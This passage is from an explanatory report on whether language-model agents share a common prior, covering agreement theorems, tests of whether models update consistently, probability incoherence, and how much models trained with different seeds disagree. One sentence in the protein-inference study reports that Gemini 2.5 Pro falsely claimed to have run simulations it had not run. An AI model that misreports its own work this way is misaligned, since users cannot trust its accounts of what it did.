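For two agents and one quantity, that is of the order of *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). Aaronson's bound does not depend on the number of states, but it assumes that the agents share a prior from the start. Without a common prior, the number of states matters, and it can be very large. A question that depends on twenty yes-or-no details has over a million states.

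This upper limit is the same however far apart the priors are. Their distance matters in Nayebi's lower bounds, which say how much communication some cases are certain to need. Nayebi's measure, ν, adds up the differences between two agents' priors without halving, so it is 1/6 for the pair of priors in the cement table. Any protocol needs at least of the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits in the worst case. If the agents' posteriors must also end up closer together than their priors were, by a fixed proportion, this rises to *MN*²(ν + log(1/ε)). The strongest bound is

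*MN*<sup>2</sup>(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits.

The result applies to agents who first construct a common prior by making their probability ratios consistent, when no single bit of their conversation shifts the likelihoods by more than a constant factor. With a million states and ν = 1/6, two agents discussing one quantity could need about 670,000 bits, up to a constant factor.

Nayebi concludes that agents should try to agree on a few important objectives rather than on everything people value. The bounds support this for the worst case, where the quantities and priors are chosen to be difficult. They don't show that two agents with slightly different priors will need a long conversation to agree on an ordinary question.

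One also cannot work out ν from the agents' present credences. When each agent has a single given prior, ν compares those starting priors, whereas Hellman's distance compares the closest priors that fit their present credences. In Hellman's eight-state example, his distance is zero but ν is 7/18. The strongest lower bound even assumes a tight structure, in which present credences always fit a common prior. Tightness is also a demanding condition. With two agents, it requires the groups in their partitions to contain fewer than two states on average, so the agents must already know nearly everything between them.

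Real agents also have to find out what each other's priors are, and small differences are hard to detect. Nayebi considers agents with limited computing power who can only draw samples from each other's distributions. For any protocol they use, some pair of agents whose priors differ by at least ν needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples before sending a first message. If two programs differ only over an event that one expects once in a million cases and the other never expects, someone comparing a few thousand of their samples will probably see no difference.

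## What in a language model could count as its prior?

The tests for a common prior assume that each agent assigns one probability to each claim. But training a language model produces weights, and the weights produce probabilities for tokens, so anyone asking whether two copies share a prior must first decide which feature of the model to call its prior.

### Four candidates

There are four obvious candidates, and copies that share one of them need not share the others.

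| Candidate | Do two instances share it? | Do two derivatives share it? | Do two models with separate pretraining on the same text share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data | Yes | Only the pretraining data | Yes |
| The weights | Yes | No | No |
| The credences the model states | Yes, in the same context | Only for claims where their numbers match | Only for claims where their numbers match |
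| The frequency of each answer over many samples | Yes, in the same context | For any claim where both nearly always give the same answer | For any claim where both nearly always give the same answer |

A prior is what an agent believes before it sees evidence, and training data are evidence. People who expect models from different companies to think alike usually point to the training text the models share, but as Konigsberg observes in the 2026 working paper *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, shared data feed the process that produces a prior and are not themselves the prior. One could instead treat the random starting weights and the training procedure as the prior, and all the training text as information. That is closer to Bayesian theory, but a network with random weights has no opinions to measure.

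Konigsberg finds the analogue of a prior in the weights. For every context, the weights fix a probability for each next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the weights define one distribution over all texts up to the maximum length. The model's probability for the next token is this distribution conditioned on the text so far. On this reading, all instances of a model have a common prior and condition it on their contexts without error.

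This distribution is over texts, not over facts about the world such as whether a bridge will close next year. Two contexts that present the same two reports in different orders are different texts, and a distribution over texts can attach any continuation to either. So two instances always have a common prior over texts, but this doesn't limit how far their credences about the bridge can differ once their contexts differ.

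One can ask the model to state a probability for the claim itself, but sampling makes the answer vary. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) removes this noise by reading the token probabilities directly. It averages the hundred possible two-digit answers, weighting each by the model's probability for its first digit times the probability for its second digit given the first. If a model would write 60 half the time and 70 the other half, its credence is about 0.65. Repeated measurements of one context agreed to within 0.005. By this measure, two instances with the same context do not disagree even if one answers 60% and the other 70%, because both answers are draws from the same distribution.

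The result still depends on how one asks. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model rated its confidence in the same answers twice, the second time with the answers already in the prompt, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small models stated confidence levels 25 to 60 percentage points above the probabilities they gave to the tokens of their answers. It is also unclear which figure to trust. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated, and shows that the conclusion can depend on how the two are compared.

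A language model can give two different probabilities for the same coin in one context. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a record of 64 tosses and measured both the probability of heads as the next token and the model's estimate of how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. When the share of heads in the record rose by ten percentage points, the next-token probability for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose by about seven points, but its estimate rose by a fifth of a point. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate followed the record almost one for one, so the gap may matter less for strong models.

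Counting a model's answers over many samples loses more information. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, always picked A when told to pick A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and always picked B when the numbers were swapped. If models treat their own credences the same way, a count shows which answer a model favours but not how strongly, so two models with credences of 0.6 and 0.95 in the same answer could appear to share a prior.

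The stated credence is the most useful of the four, provided one fixes the question and averages over repeated samples. It concerns a claim about the world, and a developer can measure it before an instance reads anything else. But it is only a starting number, and a prior also determines, by conditioning, what the agent believes after each thing it might learn.

### A report that always raises the number

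Suppose a model gives a claim a credence of 0.5 when its context contains only the question, and 0.65 when the context also contains a certain report, *whatever the report says*. The developer has told every instance about this pattern. One instance has read the report and another has not.

The possible states differ in what the report says and in whether the claim is true. The reader's information partition groups the states by what the report says, and the other instance's partition puts them all in one group. In every state, the reader's credence in the claim is 0.65 and the other instance's is 0.5, so both credences are common knowledge. Because these credences differ, Aumann's theorem implies that the two instances have no common prior, although their weights are identical.

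This also follows without the theorem. Any prior that fits the reader is a mixture of its posteriors after the different possible reports. Those posteriors are all 0.65, so the prior also gives the claim 0.65. Any prior that fits the other instance gives it 0.5. If a ticket pays a dollar when the claim is true, the reader would buy it from the other instance for 57.5 cents, and each would expect to gain 7.5 cents.

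Both instances know that the report exists. If its existence is a sign that the claim is true, that would be a reason for both of them to say 0.65, so the report's existence doesn't defend the model.

The error is in how the model updates. If favourable and unfavourable reports are equally likely, a model that moves from 0.5 to 0.65 after a favourable one must move to 0.35 after an unfavourable one. In general, the average of an agent's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is, must equal its prior. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Identical weights guarantee that two instances would respond alike to the same context, but a common prior also requires their responses to different contexts to be consistent with a single prior.

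### Do models update as conditioning requires?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reported the first martingale test of learning from examples in the context. Researchers had models continue sequences of coin tosses or of numbers from a bell curve, and checked whether the predictions drifted. With coins, the models of the time mostly passed over short continuations and failed over longer ones. With the bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

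Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where one can read the model's probability for each option exactly. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. On average, its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, whereas a Bayesian's would not shift on average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average does not establish the martingale property, because individual sequences could still move predictably.

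The test closest to this report's example comes from medicine. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, withheld one fact about a patient and asked models how likely a diagnosis was. They also asked how likely each value of the missing fact was, and how likely the diagnosis would be given each value. The average of these last answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each value, should equal the first answer. For GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, the mismatch was typically much larger than for a simple statistical model fitted to the patient data, and none of the three was consistently better than the others.

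A model can also violate the property just by reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared the credence a model expressed at the start of its written reasoning with its later credence. In 51 of 54 set-ups, models that began higher tended to move higher still. On contested opinions from an online debating forum, a starting credence ten points higher predicted an extra rise of about one point per step of reasoning. But the martingale property concerns an average over what the agent itself expects, whereas the score averages over actual questions. A perfect Bayesian whose first credences were too close to 50% would also tend to move away from 50% as it learned more, so a positive score may reflect poor first guesses as well as poor updating.

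Dhayalkar found a drift that is harder to explain by conditioning. In 73,080 exchanges, eight small models revised their credences after seeing a peer's, and the new credence often fell outside the range of the two. Conditioning alone could produce this, because two people who have seen different tosses of a coin land heads should both become more confident that it favors heads when they share what they saw. But the models also had their own biases in how they updated, and in simulations that used the measured updates, populations of four of the eight models became confident of false claims.

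#### Order and wording

An agent that conditions on the same facts in a different order ends with the same credences, but language models often don't. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few measurements. The order of the measurements didn't affect the statistical method's final state, but it could affect the language model's. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that credence depended on which of ten positions held a piece of evidence, with neutral text in the other nine. Having a model write out its reasoning changed this effect by about half a deciban, which is about three percentage points at even odds.

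These departures can be small. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, found that reordering examples changed the next-token probabilities, but the predictions were still closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies in the examples. Some order effects may also come from how the questions are asked. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether researchers asked about the strength of the evidence before or after the prior and posterior. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates conditional probabilities by asking about two statements joined by "and". Swapping the statements changed the estimates, but the paper warns that this does not prove the underlying beliefs depend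 on order.

#### Probabilities that don't add up

If the weights supplied one prior over claims, separate instances with no private information would assign coherent probabilities to related claims. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with forecasting questions. It checked whether two descriptions of one event got the same probability, whether a complete set of alternatives added up to 1, and whether a broad event was at least as likely as a narrower one inside it. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The models can evidently apply the rules, but within a chat they can also see their earlier answers and make the next one fit. Coherence within a chat is therefore weak evidence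 about whether separate instances draw on one distribution.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a November paper, measured the size of such errors for GPT-5.1 with web search.

| Rule | Average error | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.047 (squared) | The sum is typically off by about 0.22 |
| A complete set of alternatives adds up to 1 | 0.224 (squared) | The sum is typically off by about 0.47 |
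| A narrower event is no likelier than a broader one | 0.019 | The narrower event exceeds the broader one by about two points on average |

Part of this is noise between runs. Combining ten runs for each question reduced the errors in sums by 42%. If noise were the only cause, averaging ten runs would remove about 90% of a squared error, so roughly half of it looks systematic. The systematic part may not all be incoherence, because the forecaster searched the web separately for each question and so may have seen different evidence each time. If Ruth, who saw heads, forecasts heads, and Tom, who saw tails, forecasts tails, each gives a probability of 2/3, and the two add up to 4/3 even though Ruth and Tom share a prior.

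Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to reconcile the related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind each. It removed 82 to 90% of the violations and made the forecasts 9% more accurate. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers made them only 3% more accurate.

#### The same evidence in two forms

Two instances can have the same information and state the same credence, yet diverge when they learn something new. Li and colleagues gave models 64 coin tosses, either as a written-out record or as a count of heads and tails. They took cases where both forms led to the same estimate and added the same 16 tosses to each. The estimates then diverged in five of six models. In four of these, the estimate based on the count shifted more, and in the other, the estimate based on the record did.

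To compare this with conditioning, they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was equivalent to for the model. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gives 64 old tosses the same influence as 64 new ones. If half of the 64 were heads and twelve of the next sixteen are heads, the Bayesian's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 45/82, or 0.55. If a model treats the 64 tosses as though they were 20, its probability rises to 23/38, or 0.61. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights, the 64 tosses were equivalent to between 20 and 53 new tosses when presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when presented as a count. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

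Written reasoning nearly removed the difference in weight between the count and the record. Three models that reasoned before answering wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. For them, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came near 64 for both, while GPT-6 Sol gave the count only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

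Filbry and colleagues saw a similar change. They invented families of proteins and told each model the prior probability of every family and the odds of every experimental result. Models that reasoned before answering came close to the exact posterior, while those that answered at once did badly. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely claimed to have run simulations, but with a working Python environment it wrote the simulation and matched the ideal.

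This is good evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule, but the researchers supplied the prior. If two instances receive the same prior in their prompts and both calculate correctly, they have a common prior because the prompts contain it. Questions about a treaty or a bridge don't come with a list of probabilities, and on such questions, tests that use a model's own judgments still find mismatches.

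### Output distributions without beliefs

Konigsberg thinks Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models because they have no beliefs, and he treats inconsistent updating and different priors as secondary problems. In his view, a belief is about the state of the world, changes in response to evidence, and belongs to a subject who has a stake in the matter. A language model has an output distribution over strings of tokens. It may output "the chance of rain is 70%" because that string is a likely continuation, without having assigned a probability of 0.7 to rain. When its answer changes during a debate, its input has changed, but it had no stored belief to revise.

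Konigsberg also argues that two instances with the same prompt have observed the same things, so any difference between their answers comes from sampling. Two different models differ because training gave them different functions from inputs to outputs, which he does not count as different observations about the world. He calls both cases pseudo-disagreement. When Ruth learns that Tom says 1/3, she can rule out states in which he would have said something else. When one model receives a different answer from another, Konigsberg argues, it gets information about the other model but none about the claim. He concludes that debates and votes among models should not have the authority of those among human experts, although he allows that many samples can help in a search for good answers, and that wide divergence can be a sign of a hard or ambiguous question.

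He is right that two instances with the same weights and context don't disagree, if we read their probabilities directly. His general claim is weaker, first because it requires belief. Aumann's proof uses a set of states, a partition for each agent and a probability for the event in each state. It doesn't require the agents to be subjects or to have a stake in the event. A thousand copies of a coin-forecasting program satisfy the theorem, though nobody thinks they care how the coin lands. The relevant question is whether a model's credences depend on its information as conditioning requires, which has to be tested by experiment.

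Konigsberg accepts that models contain internal representations that track the truth, but compares them to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. This comparison weakens his argument, because a thermometer's reading can be informative without being a belief. If one thermometer reads 18 degrees and another reads 22, someone who has seen only the first learns about the temperature from the second.

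His better point is that fine-tuning can separate what a model represents internally from what it writes. The evidence is mixed. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could recover a prior, a likelihood and a posterior from the internal activations of models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant. This shows that a network can hold such quantities, though not that ordinary models do. For ordinary models, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden credence from many different responses to one case and uses it to predict others. A single stated probability recovered over 90% of the hidden credence's predictive power in the best models, but much less in weak ones.

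Yamin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared stated probabilities with decisions. In all sixteen combinations of model and medical task, the model's choice of diagnosis contained information about the patient that its stated probability left out. Knowing the choice improved predictions of the true condition by an average of 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. For strong models, then, a stated credence is more than a likely string of words and summarises what guides their behaviour fairly well, though it falls short of the credences Aumann's agents have.

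Accurate forecasts are a stronger answer to Konigsberg. Yuan and colleagues describe forecasting systems built on language models as now competitive with expert humans. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster had an average squared error of 0.152, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. If events that such a system puts at 80% happen much more often than events it puts at 30%, its forecasts are evidence about those events, whatever process produced them. Extra runs also help, and combining ten reduced the error by 6.6%. Because the model's output distribution tracks events, learning about the distribution from extra runs is a way of learning about the events, although Konigsberg would say that the runs reveal only the distribution.

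However, accurate forecasts do not guarantee a common prior. A forecaster can be accurate on individual questions and still assign a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.2.

Konigsberg's argument about information also doesn't cover the most common arrangement in teams of agents, where each instance reads different documents. If one instance has a patient's scan and another has the blood tests, each has observed something about the patient that the other has not. This is private information in Aumann's sense, and their disagreement can be evidence in the same way as Ruth's and Tom's.

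The disagreement can be informative even if the instances have no common prior. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 after a favourable report and to 0.6 after an unfavourable one. Both numbers are above 0.5, so it is not conditioning on any prior that gives the claim 0.5. But another instance that knows how the model responds can tell from its credence which report it has read. The model that says 0.65 after any report also has private information, but other instances can learn none of it from that credence. A developer can tell which kind of model she has by giving fresh instances different versions of the report and comparing their credences with that of an instance that has read none.

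## Does training on the same data give models the same probabilities?

Two separately pretrained models end up with different weights. If a model's weights define its prior over texts, as Konigsberg proposes, the two models have different priors. But both may have learned from the same trillions of words, and one might expect that much shared text to outweigh an accidental difference at the start of training. Statisticians expect something similar of people. Savage thought probabilities were personal, but he also wanted to explain how we "often acquire practically identical opinions in the light of evidence".

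The usual argument that shared evidence leads to agreement goes back to Savage's 1954 book, according to *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016). A Bayesian who gives the truth positive probability will eventually learn it if the evidence bears on it. Two such people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however far apart they began.

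### A thousand tosses of one coin

Ruth's uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), one of a family called the Beta distributions. After seeing *M* heads and *N* tails, someone with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of (*a* + *M*)/(*a* + *b* + *M* + *N*), as if they had seen *a* extra heads and *b* extra tails. Suppose Omar's prior is Beta(10, 1), so he expects heads before he has seen any tosses.

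| What both have seen | Ruth's probability of heads | Omar's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 heads in 10 tosses | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 0.500 | 0.504 |

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose two agents watch the same endless sequence and, as *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) puts it, "agree on what events are possible". That is, neither gives probability zero to an event that has positive probability for the other. Their opinions about the rest of the sequence then merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities, across all future events, shrinks to zero. Both agents are certain in advance that this will happen.

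The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio between the probabilities of the record so far under the two agents' priors. Under Ruth's prior, any particular sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails was about fifty times as probable as under Omar's. Each new toss multiplies Ruth's probability for the record by the probability she gave that toss, and Omar's by the probability he gave it. If the agents agree on what is possible, the ratio settles at a positive, finite value. Further tosses then hardly change it, so the two must be giving nearly equal probabilities to whatever comes next.

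People who watch the same coin agree about the next toss much sooner than they agree about everything else. After a thousand tosses, Ruth and Omar differ by less than half a percentage point on the next one, but Ruth puts the probability that the coin favours heads at 50% and Omar puts it at 61%. In QuantEcon's simulation, a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior watch 600 tosses. They end up about one percentage point apart on the next toss, but they still differ by 23 points on some event in the coin's future tosses.

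### A coin that nobody tosses

Now suppose there is a second coin that nobody ever tosses, and Ruth and Omar each have the same prior about it as they had about the first. If they think the two coins are unrelated, even a million tosses of the first leave them at 0.50 and 0.91 for the second. The theorem does not apply because the second coin is not part of the sequence they are watching.

They might think the coins are related. If Omar gives an even chance that the second coin has exactly the same bias as the first, his probability of heads on the second coin falls from 0.91 to 0.71 after the thousand tosses, halfway between 0.504 and 0.91. It then stops falling, because tosses of the first coin give him no evidence about whether the coins are alike. A person's prior determines how much evidence about one thing changes their probabilities for another, and two people can disagree about that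 too.

*Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) shows that agents with different priors normally disagree even when they always receive the same information. Unless that information will eventually settle every question, updating puts few limits on how far apart their beliefs can remain. Even if it will, almost any finite series of beliefs fits some prior. The main requirement is that whenever news could raise the agent's probability, other news could lower it, and vice versa. Agreement is guaranteed eventually in this case, but not by any particular time.

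### What the agents think possible

The condition that the agents agree on what is possible also applies to endless records of data, not just finite ones. Suppose Faye is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, and Gus is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both give every finite record of tosses a positive probability, yet neither will ever change their mind. They disagree about endless records, since Faye is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 0.5 and Gus is sure that it will be 0.6. The ratio in QuantEcon's proof therefore drifts towards zero or infinity instead of settling at a positive number.

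Someone could exploit this by betting against them. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a version of the theorem in which either two forecasters' predictions converge or successful bets can discredit at least one of them. If the coin is fair, a gambler can win steadily from Gus by betting on tails.

Ruth and Faye also disagree about what is possible, because Ruth's uniform prior gives probability zero to any exact bias, including one half. But if the coin is fair, Ruth's probability of heads on the next toss approaches Faye's 0.5. Their only lasting disagreement is about whether the long-run share of heads will be *exactly* one half, which Faye gives probability 1 and Ruth gives probability 0. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker kind of merging that covers only events in the near future, and finds many cases in which it occurs without agreement on what is possible.

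Some economists doubt that rationality alone will produce even the weaker kind. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs, and that these restrictions should come from evidence about human behaviour.

### Unsure how to read the signals

Anna and Ben heard the same adviser but drew opposite conclusions because they disagreed completely about what the adviser's answers meant. Acemoglu and colleagues' 2016 paper shows that even a tiny disagreement about what evidence means can lead people to different conclusions.

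Suppose an adviser says every day whether the same claim is true. Cara starts with a credence of 1/3 in the claim and thinks the adviser is right 70% of the time. Dev starts at 2/3 and thinks the adviser is right 71% of the time. Each is 99% sure that their own figure is correct to within a quarter of a percentage point. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the adviser could say "yes" on any proportion of days, whether or not the claim is true. The adviser says "yes" on 70% of days.

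After a thousand days, Cara and Dev are both almost sure that the claim is true, because Dev can attribute the difference between 700 and 710 "yes" answers to chance. After a hundred thousand days, he no longer can, so he concludes that the answers are uninformative and his credence returns to 2/3, while Cara remains almost sure. If the adviser had said "yes" on 71% of days, Dev would have remained almost sure and Cara's credence would have returned to 1/3.

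If the band around each figure and the 1% of doubt are small enough, each agent is nearly certain from the start that it will learn the truth and the other will not. This holds however close their two figures are, as long as the bands do not overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding some arbitrarily small uncertainty to any model in which agents would otherwise come to agree can produce this effect. The agents' beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. The effect occurs when the agents give fairly large probabilities to figures far from the expected one, as in a Pareto distribution, and disappears when those probabilities shrink as fast as in a bell curve.

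Dev's change of mind is reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it to the reasoning of inspectors who look for nuclear residue in a country that may have a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would be very strong evidence of a programme, but residue in every building would suggest that the measurements were wrong.

Cara and Dev still agree about how often the adviser will say "yes", as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires, but they disagree about whether the claim is true. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, which corresponds to predicting the adviser's answers. Two models could therefore predict equally well what people will write about a treaty and still give different probabilities that the treaty will hold.

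### Same text, different seeds

Training also only loosely resembles conditioning. A Bayesian reaches the same posterior whatever order the evidence comes in, but the order of the text affects a network's final weights, and training stops after a finite amount of text. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about two training runs, and researchers have to measure how much the resulting models differ.

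*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds throughout training. At first the models agreed because they all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. They then converged sharply, diverged sharply, and slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry the content.

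The same pattern appears in tests of grammar. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether three models that differed only in seed gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale of learning from 0 to 1. The few constructions with larger gaps tended to be ones the models had learned poorly, such as one with a gap of 0.18 and an average accuracy of 75%.

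An unlucky seed can have a much larger effect. *PolyPythias* (2025) released fifty pretraining runs of small models from the Pythia family, which share a design and a training text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the probabilities from nine seeds of the 410-million-weight model. Two seeds gave probabilities very different from those of all the others, and both had sudden spikes in error during training.

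### How far apart are the seeds?

The most extensive measurements are in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026). The paper measures a language model's error by the standard loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It pools several models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling so that the pooled probabilities add up to 1. The *spread* is the models' average loss minus the pool's loss, and it is zero if the models agree completely.

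In the bridge example, the two seeds gave closing probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, and their pool gives 0.396. If the bridge closes, the seeds' average loss is 0.949 and the pool's loss is 0.927, so the spread is 0.021. If it stays open, the losses are 0.525 and 0.504, and the spread is still 0.021. With this kind of pool, the spread depends only on the predictions, not on the outcome. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the spread by *S*/(*S* − 1) for *S* models, which puts pairs and larger groups on the same scale. For the two seeds, this gives 0.043.

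They measured spread on web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. These are the families in which the models of each size differ only in seed:

| Family | Number of weights | Runs at each size | Spread per byte, smallest to largest model | Exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 405 million | 6 to 10 | 0.047 to 0.030 | 0.14 |
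| DataDecide, trained on the C4 web text | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.034 to 0.021 | 0.16 |
| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma mixture | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.027 to 0.020 | 0.15 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.031 to 0.016 | 0.20 |

A byte is roughly one character, and a token in the Delphi test averaged about five bytes. The spread between the largest Delphi models was therefore about 0.08 per token, nearly twice that of the bridge example, although a next token has thousands of possible values and the bridge example has two. Among small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, runs that differed in both starting weights and text order had about 4% more spread on average than runs that differed only in starting weights.

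Spread is proportional to *n*<sup>−γ</sup>, where *n* is the number of weights, so a smaller γ means that spread falls more slowly as models grow. Across all the families, γ ranged from about 0.08, in the small models trained for the study, to 0.20 in Delphi. Halving the spread takes 32 times as many weights at 0.20, about 150 times as many at 0.14, and several thousand times as many at 0.08. Spread fell slowly in every family, though the exact exponents depend on choices such as which failed runs to leave out. Keeping the outlying Pythia runs, for example, would raise that family's exponent from 0.14 to 0.17.

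More training text did not close the gap either. The spread among the small models showed almost no change when the training text increased sixteenfold, from 25 to 400 bytes per weight. On Savage's argument, the extra evidence should have brought them closer. It likely did not because nearly every long passage is new, so a model seldom predicts a continuation it has seen many times. It has to generalise from similar passages, and the training text does not fix which passages count as similar. The models are then more like Ruth and Omar guessing about a related coin than predicting the same coin after a thousand tosses.

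Two models reading the same document are closer to the theorem's setting, since each conditions its own distribution over texts on the same growing record. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with pairs of similarly sized models from two successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The spread shrank considerably over the first few words. After that, each doubling of the context, up to 32,768 tokens, reduced it by only one or two thousandths per token, and in the DataDecide models trained on C4 it rose slightly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns endless records. Two language models give every finite text a positive probability, but that isn't enough to guarantee that they converge, since Faye and Gus did the same.

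Spread also depends on what the models are predicting. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain a separate model was about them. As models grew, spread fell faster on the easy tokens, so the hard ones made up a growing share of the total. Spread was higher on specialised material (chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs) than on web pages, in some cases several times higher.

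None of these experiments compared two seeds' credences on an open question. Most tokens in a web page are easier to predict than whether a treaty will hold, so the average spread probably understates how much seeds disagree about the treaty. Ruth and Omar also show that near-agreement on the next observation can coexist with an eleven-point gap on a claim about what produced it. But two seeds may also differ over how to phrase a sentence and still agree about the treaty. Finding out would require reading several seeds' credences on the same questions, as Dhayalkar did for a single model.

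### Errors that every seed shares

Suppose two models trained with different random seeds both give a probability of 0.3 to events that happen 60% of the time. Their predictions agree exactly, but both are badly wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate the error that shows up as disagreement between models from the error that all the models share.

Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Call this minimum the floor. A typical model's loss above the floor then has two parts:

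average loss − floor = spread + (loss of the pool − floor).

The spread is *visible*, since anyone with several models can calculate it without knowing the right answers. The other part is *invisible*, because it remains after pooling and can't be detected from the models' disagreement. For the largest Delphi models, the average loss is 0.446 per byte and the estimated floor is 0.334, so a better model could remove 0.113. The spread is 0.016, or about 14% of that removable loss.

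Across the seed comparisons, the visible part was between 5% and 15% of the reducible error. The floor used in this calculation is its main weakness. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set it at 0.334, the lowest loss that any model they tested had achieved on the same pages, but the true floor may be lower. With a floor of 0.260, the bottom of the range they consider plausible, the Delphi figure falls to about 9%. With either floor, the models share most of their reducible error.

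As models grow, the invisible part of the error shrinks faster than the spread, so the visible share rises. If the trends continued to a trillion weights, the central estimates put the visible share between 17% and 33% in the five families of public models (the four in the table and the Qwen pairs). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues present this as a reason to combine several models, and it also helps with measuring uncertainty. Even then, at least two thirds of the error would not show up in the models' disagreement.

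If models trained with different seeds give similar probabilities, that is weak evidence that the probabilities are right and better evidence that the models respond to the training text in a similar way.

### What sharing part of a training run does

Models derived from one base model share the pretraining run as well as the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a run by *branching*. They trained small models that read and predict one byte at a time, the largest with 170 million weights. At four points in training, they copied the partly trained model and let the copy continue through the remaining text in a different order, while the original kept its own order. When both had finished, they compared the spread between the original and the copy with the spread between two runs that shared only the text.

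| Share of training in common | Spread lost, measured at six sizes | Spread lost according to the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −4% to 10% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 3% to 17% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 28% to 34% | 34% |
| 50% | Not measured | 63% |
| 62.5% | 62% to 75% | 70% |
| 90% | Not measured | 82% |

The formula is

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)<sup>0.445</sup>.

Because the exponent is close to one half, the early part of training affects the spread most relative to its length. Sharing the first eighth of training removes about a third of the spread. Copies that separate halfway keep a little over a third of it, even though each processes the second half in its own order.

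The measured column comes from held-out text of the kind the models trained on, and the formula comes from the recent web pages, but the two agree fairly well. The figure for 90% lies outside the measured range, and the formula is wrong at complete sharing, where it gives a loss of 86% even though two identical models would have lost all of their spread. The experiment had only one original run at each size. At the latest branching point, the largest model kept 38% of its spread and a much smaller one kept 25%, so the formula may exaggerate the loss in models with billions of weights. Nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

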